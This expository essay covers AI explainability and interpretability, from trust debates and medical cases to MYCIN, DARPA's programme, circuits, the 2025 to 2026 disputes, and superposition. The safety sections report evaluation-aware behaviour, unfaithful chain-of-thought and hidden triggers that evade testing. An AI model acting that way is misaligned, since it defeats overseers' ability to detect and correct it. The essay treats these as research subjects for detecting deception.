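Governments often recommend explainability as a way to win public trust. Australia's federal government did so in September 2024, in a policy on its own use of AI, after noting that public trust was low. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2025) argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability. Baron accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly do require it, but argues that they are inappropriate for AI.

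Baron explained the argument in a 2025 radio interview, *AI, reliability and trust*, on the Philosopher's Zone. He began with plain reliance, the attitude people have to a ladder when they climb it. Whether a doctor should rely on a diagnostic system depends on how accurate it is and whether it stays accurate in different conditions, such as with patients in America, Australia and Europe. Researchers can measure both from the outputs. Baron imagines someone finding an alien device that recommends recipes. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but its recipes keep suiting the person who found it. After enough of them, he thinks, it is perfectly fine to rely on the device, and an explanation would make this easier but isn't necessary.

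Trust usually involves more than reliance. A person may stop asking whether she should use a system at all, which Baron calls an unquestioning attitude. Or she may let the system decide things for her, much as people give a lawyer power of attorney. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, describes trust in this second way, as discretionary authority that clinicians give to a system over medical questions. They expect the system to work as its makers promised, and can hold the makers responsible if it does not. Baron thinks a good record is enough for either attitude.

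Trusting a friend to look after one's cat is different, because it includes believing that the friend will act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. That belief is reasonable only if one understands why the friend acts. Baron agrees that trusting an AI system in this way would require an explanation of its decisions. But he considers such trust a mistake, because he finds it implausible that current systems have minds capable of goodwill. People can reasonably ask for goodwill from those who design, sell and use the system.

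Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. Robertson answered in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, at least when people have enough past cases of the right kind to support a sound induction.

Baron's conclusion depends on future cases resembling past ones. Network A has a perfect record of measuring the difference between two numbers when each is 0 or 1, but it fails when they are 2 and 0. The recipe device carries the same risk, though a bad recipe does little harm. Explaining how a network works inside is one way to find out how closely future cases must resemble past ones.

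Baron gives two reasons for wanting explanations, and neither has much to do with whether people can trust a machine. He says that someone who receives a welfare debt calculated by AI needs an explanation good enough to let them challenge it. He also thinks a society might be morally better off if it gave up some efficiency to use systems it understood.

### Reliability in medicine

Doctors have used other treatments besides acetaminophen without being able to explain them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they are still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

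Some bioethicists conclude that hospitals should treat a diagnostic network much like a drug, testing it for one use, comparing it with standard care in a prospective trial, approving it for that use only, and continuing to check the results. They would prefer an opaque system that passes to a less accurate readable one, which would miss more illnesses or send more healthy people for unnecessary tests.

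In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their example, an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

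Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of a system's reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, vary the model to see whether a result depends on an accident of its construction, look at how similar systems have performed, and ask experts to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma consider expert judgment especially important in medicine, partly because reliability varies from one institution to another. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, whereas a drug is at least chemically the same in both places.

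Durán and Jongsma also argue against the alternative. They say a program that shows how another one works would itself have to be transparent before anyone had reason to believe it, which is close to the regress that Afroogh and colleagues describe. This objection is fair against a heatmap that nobody has checked, but weaker against an explanation that people can test on the original network. For example, they can test the claim about h2 in network A by setting h2 to 0.

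Their position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They introduce computational reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, but later propose transparency as an additional indicator of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". They do not explain how these two claims fit together.

Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not yet in acting on it, a more cautious position than their paper's title suggests. For example, a system may correctly report that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Neither the report nor an explanation of the network's hidden layers would settle which course to take.

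They answer two common ethical objections similarly. Doctors cannot fully explain an MRI scanner, but remain accountable for using it. A patient who would accept a shorter life with less suffering needs a choice of treatments and a doctor who can explain what each would mean. If the system offers only the treatment that prolongs life most, the problem is the lack of choice, which transparency would not fix.

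Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, attributed some of the doubts about reliabilism to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". Other defenders of interpretability argue that a system's superior accuracy will help nobody if clinicians refuse to use it because they cannot interpret it. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients cared about reliability, well-trained doctors and human involvement, but these studies do not cover the clinicians who would have to adopt the system.

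*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability. A system that advises a doctor can be acceptable where one that acts alone would not be. A doctor who wants an explanation may also be satisfied with an external one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether explanations have these effects has to be tested by experiment.

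### Right for the wrong reason

The argument from reliability holds only if testing would reveal a serious fault. Engineers usually take their test cases from the same source as their training data, so if a misleading pattern runs through all of the data, a system that relies on it will do well in both training and testing.

The standard example is a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was more accurate than the readable models. But it also predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive.

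A test would not catch this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients. All 100 asthmatics went to intensive care, and 5 of them died. Of the other 900 patients, 99 died. A model that predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else fits these records exactly, and it will fit next year's too if the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. But if the hospital starts using the model to decide whom to send home, the asthmatics will lose the intensive care that made their risk low.

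The researchers found the problem by reading another model, not by looking inside the neural network. The other model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned that might need correcting, so they preferred a less accurate model that they could read.

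The bioethicists who favour testing over explanation interpret the case differently. In their view, the low figure for asthmatics was correct as a forecast of who will die under existing care. Using it to decide who needs care would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. They add that a readable model can encourage this kind of misuse, because people tend to mistake its associations for causes.

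They are right about the forecast, but their remedy works only if someone sees that a model suited to one purpose may not suit the other. Here the asthma rule made people see this. External methods can also expose such patterns, as LIME did with the huskies and the snow. They do so most easily when someone examines a case where the pattern matters, or varies the right input. An internal explanation is attractive because it might reveal a pattern nobody had thought to look for. Even a partial explanation is useful for this, since finding one fault helps even if most of the network remains obscure.

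### Learning what the network has found

Networks sometimes detect patterns that specialists have missed. Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could usually predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs contained this information. The network's accuracy shows that photographs of men's and women's retinas differ, but not how they differ.

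A scientist who wants to know what the network is responding to has more use for an internal explanation than Lucie or CK does. A heatmap might highlight the blood vessels, but the scientist would still have to find out whether their width, colour or branching matters. She could use an external method, altering the photographs one property at a time and watching the output. However, she can only test properties she has thought of, and she is studying the network because it may be responding to one that nobody has thought of.

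Even a correct explanation of the network would only be the start of a discovery. In work by Bayati and colleagues (2014), a negative cocaine test was associated with a higher predicted risk of hospital readmission. The result itself would not make patients ill, though doctors may order the test for patients who already worry them. An explanation of the model can show that it uses the test result, but finding out why the result is associated with readmission takes separate research on patients.

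Philosophers of science have also debated whether opaque AI damages science as a cooperative enterprise. Scientists depend on results they cannot check themselves, so they must trust that someone takes responsibility for those results. Koskinen argues that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an epistemically opaque system. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility, partly because human thinking is opaque in similar ways. If Peters is right, scientists may use a network's results in good conscience without understanding the network, though they will still not have learned what it found in the data.

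### When behaviour may mislead

All the arguments from a good record assume that a system's behaviour so far is a fair sample of its behaviour in future. People who work on AI safety are worried about systems for which that may be false. The worry can be illustrated by adding one neuron to network A:

h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 100)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 1000·h4

If testers never use a number above 50, the sum of the inputs never exceeds 100, so h4 stays at 0 and the new network behaves exactly like the old one. With inputs of 60 and 60, h4 is 20 and adds 20,000 to the output. Tests that stay within that limit of 50 can't reveal this, but anyone who reads the two formulas can see it.

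Rare faults are hard to find even without such a boundary. If one conversation in a million leads a chatbot to do something dangerous, a test of 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case. Testers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. In a chatbot that has a billion conversations a month, the fault would occur about a thousand times a month.

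One reason to look inside a model is that it might be behaving well because it is being watched. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, discussed this possibility in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that training could produce an ability to deceive people or an inclination to seek power without anyone intending it. Researchers who can see only behaviour would struggle to catch a model doing this, or to prove to sceptics that the danger is real. Amodei hopes for a tool like a medical scan, which developers could use to find a problem and, after further training to fix it, to check whether the fix had worked. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

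Amodei also said that opacity keeps AI out of mortgage decisions because the law requires explanations for them. In Europe this is at most partly true, since a lender may be able to meet the requirement with a counterfactual. His argument about deception does not depend on the law, and counterfactuals would not answer it, because they too record how the model behaves when someone runs it.

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of trouble, which seems easier than examining the network's internals. But this text is output the network generates one token at a time, not a record of its activations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much the text leaves out. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice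 questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of them.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, had become harder to monitor. A developer can still restrict what such a model can do and log its actions. Those measures limit the damage but give little insight into why the model acts as it does or what it would do with fewer restrictions.

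Checking that a model is not deceptive is the strongest reason for opening the box, and also the hardest to satisfy. An engineer looking for errors can use a partial explanation that reveals one fault, but someone who wants assurance that a model is not deceptive needs to know that the explanation has not missed the part that matters. A scan that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. Even meeting Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems would leave some undetected.

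| Motive | Explanation needed | Must it be internal? |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Which data counted, and what change would have altered the result | No, though an internal account could reveal hidden inferences about sensitive traits |
| Trust | Evidence of a good record in similar cases, and people who answer for failures | No |
| Medical use | Evidence from trials in the setting where doctors will use the system | No |
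| Finding errors | The patterns on which the system relies | Not always, but external tests can miss patterns that nobody suspects |
| Scientific discovery | The property the network has picked up, in terms that scientists can test | Usually |
| Safety | What the model would do where tests do not reach, and why | Yes, where behaviour may mislead |

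## How the research programme took shape

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its own conclusions. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written after questioning specialists. One of its several hundred rules covered patients with a primary infection of the blood. If the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence (0.7 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that they were *Bacteroides*.

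When MYCIN prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. After a diagnosis, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These printouts were internal explanations in the full sense because they showed the rules the system itself used to reach its conclusions, in a form a doctor could read.

William Clancey discovered a limit of MYCIN's explanations when he used its rules to build GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. The doctors who supplied the rule knew the reason, but nobody had put it into the program.

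A neural network has weights rather than explicit rules, but some hidden neurons turned out to be interpretable. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Some of its hidden neurons came to track a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input did not state any of these. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this among the early attempts to learn what networks represent. Hinton's work did not yet give doctors or engineers anything like MYCIN's printouts.

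### Turning networks into rules

In the 1990s, researchers tried to explain trained networks by converting them into rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed the techniques in 1995 and divided them mainly by how much of the network they used. Decompositional methods derive rules for each neuron from its weights. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and find rules that reproduce its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

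In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described SUBSET, a decompositional algorithm. It treats each neuron as on or off and looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch it on. In network A, either input is enough for h1, while h2 needs both. The output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off, because h2 subtracts more than h1 adds. Together, these rules give "on if either input is on, but not both". They follow the network's own structure, but they show only that h1 is on when both inputs are on, not that its value is 2.

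The search takes too long for large networks because a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs to check. One of SmartCredit's neurons, with 128 inputs, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Some practical versions limited the size of the sets. Others grouped connections with similar weights, which also gave more compact rules, such as "on if at least two of these three inputs are on".

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is a pedagogical algorithm that grows a decision tree from the network's outputs. At each branch, it chooses the test that best separates examples with different outputs. If too few examples reach a branch, it generates more that meet the conditions leading to it and runs them through the network. It first extends the branches where the tree's output differs from the network's in the most cases, and it stops when the tree reaches a set size. Because TREPAN doesn't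 use the network's weights, it would produce the same tree for network A and network B if their inputs were limited to 0 and 1.

Andrews and his co-authors also distinguished a rule's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the facts, from its fidelity, meaning its agreement with the network. The equality rule has perfect fidelity to network A when each input is 0 or 1. Other researchers in the 1990s worked on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They extracted small diagrams of states and transitions, called finite automata, from these networks. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between this work and today's attempts to find circuits in language models.

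### The name and the DARPA programme

The phrase "explainable AI" came from work on a military training game. In 2004, Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso described an "explainable artificial intelligence system" for Full Spectrum Command, a simulation in which US Army officers practised leading an infantry company. After an exercise, a trainee could ask the computer-controlled soldiers what they had done and why. The system was closer to MYCIN than to a neural network, because programmers had written the soldiers' behaviour and the system could look up the answers.

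The term became common after DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it for a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. By then deep networks had overtaken other methods in image and speech recognition. DARPA wanted machine learning that stayed accurate while becoming easier to explain, so that users could understand it, trust it to the right degree and manage it. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA named three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, using models with a readable structure, and inferring a readable model from the behaviour of a black box. Only the first involved looking for an explanation inside a deep network.

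David Gunning, who had started the programme, reviewed its results with three colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and reading an explanation could become a burden. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Gunning and his colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution because different users needed different explanations. The teams had mostly measured whether explanations helped people, and an explanation can help without correctly describing what happens inside a network.

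Much of the field had meanwhile turned to external methods such as LIME and SHAP, largely for practical reasons. LIME works without access to a model's weights, and the same software can be used on a decision tree or a deep network. Within minutes, it can explain a decision in terms of income or debt, which is what a rejected loan applicant asks about. Reading the weights offered none of these advantages, and networks had grown far beyond the size that SUBSET could handle. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, had about 60 million parameters.

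### From neurons to circuits

Some researchers kept studying what happened inside the networks. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show which patterns in a picture activated AlexNet's internal units. As Barez and colleagues recount, the early layers responded to edges and the deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. Others found neurons in recurrent language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most of this work was manual, and a list of interpretable neurons did not explain how a network used them.

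In *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), published in the online journal Distill, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a way to go further. They studied InceptionV1, an image classification network, and claimed that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They considered the third claim the most speculative.

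In one of their circuits, a car-detecting neuron received input from earlier neurons that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window neurons were positive for the upper part of the neuron's field of view and negative for the lower part, and the weights from the wheel neurons were the reverse. So the neuron responded most strongly to windows above wheels. Anyone could read this from the weights, much as SUBSET's rules are read from weights, but Olah and his colleagues proposed to understand the network one piece at a time instead of converting it all at once. Biologists began to study tissue this way once microscopes showed them cells.

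*Zoom In* also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious common meaning. This was an obstacle to the claim that features are understandable, which could be true only if features were something other than single neurons.

Olah called this kind of research "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps and similar techniques. Groups that had studied vision and language separately later came together under the name, and researchers now apply it to older work too. The term still has no agreed definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not share a formal account of what makes a description "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues count a method as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions.

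Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more philosophical definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define the field as producing falsifiable explanations of the network itself, in terms of causes and of things that really exist inside it. They also defend the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. This is the most explicit form of the internal view, but it is a claim about networks that a definition cannot make true.

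Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021, and the work moved from images to language models. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the immediate priority as superposition, the overlapping storage of features that would explain neurons such as the one that responds to both cats and cars. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the overlapping features, seemed to offer a solution and raised hopes of reading whole models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history of the field, dates the excitement to 2023 and the disappointment to 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapped the same model and got different results. It describes renewed interest since then in many techniques, none of which is expected to explain everything on its own.

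### Who does the work now

Mechanistic interpretability is now a field of several hundred people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, said it had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds within five years. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have teams, and academic groups at Oxford, Tel Aviv, Edinburgh and elsewhere study models with public weights or small models they train themselves. Far fewer people work on each approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on the task-driven kind of interpretability that Nanda's team had adopted.

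In February 2026 the interpretability start-up Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the company rejects "the idea that AI needs to be a black box" and aims for AI systems that people design intentionally. Its customers could then correct a model as well as inspect it.

OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Seyfferth (2026) summarised the report in German on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*. The reported price of more than $5 billion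 may reflect how much OpenAI wanted Goodfire's tools, but it is not evidence that they can explain a breach.

Governments also take part. Ayonrinde works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with the National Science Foundation and the government's centre for AI standards. DARPA's earlier programme had concentrated on users. The recommendation arose partly from concern about using AI in defence when even its developers cannot say why it produces a given output.

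### Is the goal worth pursuing?

Amodei's hope for a medical scan of AI models soon drew criticism. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied in AI Frontiers with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They thought researchers had been trying to understand the wrong kind of thing, because a deep network is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule.

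Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the size of advanced models, whose weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, they reasoned, engineers could probably have built something far smaller. A summary will also tend to leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule works, and those are often the cases that make a system dangerous.

Citing the field's record, Hendrycks and Hiscott called its returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible, but the components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed several other techniques that had caused excitement and then disappointed.

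The argument from size is weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, because such an explanation can omit most of the model. Their list of failures also includes saliency maps, which many researchers would not count as mechanistic.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to open the black box. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns in a model's internal states across many neurons and changes them, for example to make the model more honest. They disagree with Olah's programme about the level at which to look, and they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

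In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, answers doubts similar to those of Hendrycks and Hiscott, though he does not name them. He observes that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists face a harder task and have not given up. He also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, used their visualisations to design a better image classifier.

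On safety, though, Potts agrees with much of the criticism. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail.

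### Complete or partial understanding

By the end of 2025, the argument was taking place within the field. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published on 1 December. His team would now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which resemble the problems they expect later.

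The main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

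Nobody had explained how the model recognised a test. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that useful work does not need deep understanding, and notes that sparse autoencoders, despite years of effort, did no better here than the simple subtraction. Partial understanding still left a gap, because the intervention only reduced the model's awareness of being tested, and nobody could say what the rate would have been with no awareness at all.

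The team gave technical reasons for its change of mind. The summaries that sparse autoencoders produce still differ from the original activations, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Networks can also repair themselves (self-repair). When researchers switch off one part, other parts may take over its work, so the output barely changes and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the part was unimportant. In network A, setting h2 to 0 shows its effect clearly because nothing else can replace it. Modern models also use tools and write long chains of reasoning, so one forward pass through the network is only a small part of what they do.

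The statement acknowledges that a method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail on the real problem. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss every strategic lie. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether a task still resembles the real problem. Some proxy tasks test understanding fairly directly. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers try to discover it without being told what it is.

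Within days, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for the company. He compared partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but nobody knows when it will stop working. A programmer who opens a debugger can see what the software is doing and often finds that several assumptions were wrong. Gao wants to know why a safety method works before relying on it for future models, which will probably differ a great deal from present ones.

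Gao also argued that progress towards the ambitious aim can be measured. For a feature, researchers can describe in words when it should be active, replace its real activations with ones predicted from the description, and check whether the model still performs well. For a circuit, they can disrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. Gao wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has proposed. He saw this as room to improve, and as a reason to reward rigour over impressive-looking results.

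Gao's evidence of progress was a comparison with 2022, when researchers explained how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team could explain behaviour of about the same complexity with around half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models with most of their connections removed to make them easier to read. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder, though he expects the technique can be extended to existing models. The plan is to understand a model as large as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the lessons on GPT-2.

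A commenter on his post asked what "full understanding" could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model. Perhaps it means only being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But a fully reliable answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it wrong, and that again requires all the detail. If good but imperfect answers are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. Another reader asked whether each explanation might hold only for some inputs, so that researchers could explain every case separately and still have no explanation of the whole model.

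These objections show that literal completeness cannot be the standard, but the two programmes still differ on what to do when a method works and nobody knows why. Google DeepMind would use it, test it on harder tasks and move on, while Gao would keep studying it. Gao's approach better suits anyone who needs assurance against deception, but it may never succeed.

The dispute continued in 2026. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the new approach "quietly broken" and objected to judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen metric. In their survey, Barez and colleagues now list six research orientations without ranking them. These include the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, studying how internal mechanisms form during training, training models to report on themselves, and using AI to automate the analysis. They also observe that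 models designed for readability, like Gao's, make the distinction between the two camps less clear. They warn that the field has largely assumed, rather than tested, that understanding a model makes it safer.

The ambitious aim has gained new supporters. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire. He argues that networks may be more legible than researchers had thought. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

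## Finding units inside a network that people can read

To describe the inside of a network, researchers first have to decide which parts to describe. A single weight is too small to mean much, and a whole layer does too many things at once. Neurons are the obvious choice, and they were the right one for network A. But for several years most researchers in mechanistic interpretability believed that neurons were the wrong units for large networks, and they built tools to find better ones. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief before arguing against it in his October 2026 essay.

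### Reading a single neuron

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running many inputs through the network, recording the neuron's activation on each, and looking at the inputs that activate it most. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a neuron probably represents dogs if it is active whenever the input involves a dog and at no other time. With image networks, researchers can also start with random noise and gradually adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, which produces a picture of what the neuron responds to most strongly.

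Both methods produce a guess that needs testing. If the twenty pictures that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs, the neuron may be responding to fur, snouts or grass. It may also respond weakly to many things that don't appear in those pictures, and later layers receive these weak responses too.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when no single label fits it. The InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, named after its layer and position, became the standard example because it responds to both cats and cars. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors took it as evidence that the network had put unrelated things into one neuron.

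*Zoom In* also described a circuit that suggested a reason. A car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. The paper interpreted this as a way of saving space, an idea called superposition. A picture rarely shows a car and a dog in the same spot, so the dog neurons would otherwise be unused when a car is there, and a combination of them could store the car signal until a later layer needed it.

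*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against equating the two terms. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for all its features. Suppose a dog adds 1 to each of two neurons, and a car adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to dogs and cars, but half the sum of their activations gives the dog exactly, and half the difference gives the car. The two features fit into two neurons without interfering with each other, though someone looking at one neuron at a time would still find it confusing.

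### Three features in two neurons

The superposition hypothesis applies when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then has its own direction, meaning a pattern of activations that it adds when it is present, and the directions have to overlap. The smallest case is three features in two neurons. Let the activations of the two neurons be positive or negative, so that they mark a point on a plane, and let the features be three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

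d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. For two arrows of length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees.

| Features present | Activations | Read-out for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
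| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, but ReLU removes them, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. With two features present, it recovers each at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

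Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The average squared error of the three readings is then about 0.00015. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and dropped the third, the error would be 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature were present half the time, superposition would do slightly worse than dropping one (0.56 against 0.5). The blogger dipamp, in *the shape of thoughts*, gives Python functions and swimming as an example of two concepts that rarely appear in the same context and could therefore share neurons with little error.

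Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, so a layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn overlapping arrangements when features are rare. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents superposition as the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons.

Packing features more tightly also requires subtracting a constant from each reading before applying ReLU. For example, five features in two neurons would be 72 degrees apart, so if only one were active, the readings would be 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU alone would let the two readings of 0.31 through. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading first removes them, but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

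### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores features this way, then researchers who want to read it have to find the directions, and nobody tells them how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. They run a large amount of text through the model they are studying and record its activations at one place. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations, f, and tries to rebuild x from it. The rebuilt version is x̂:

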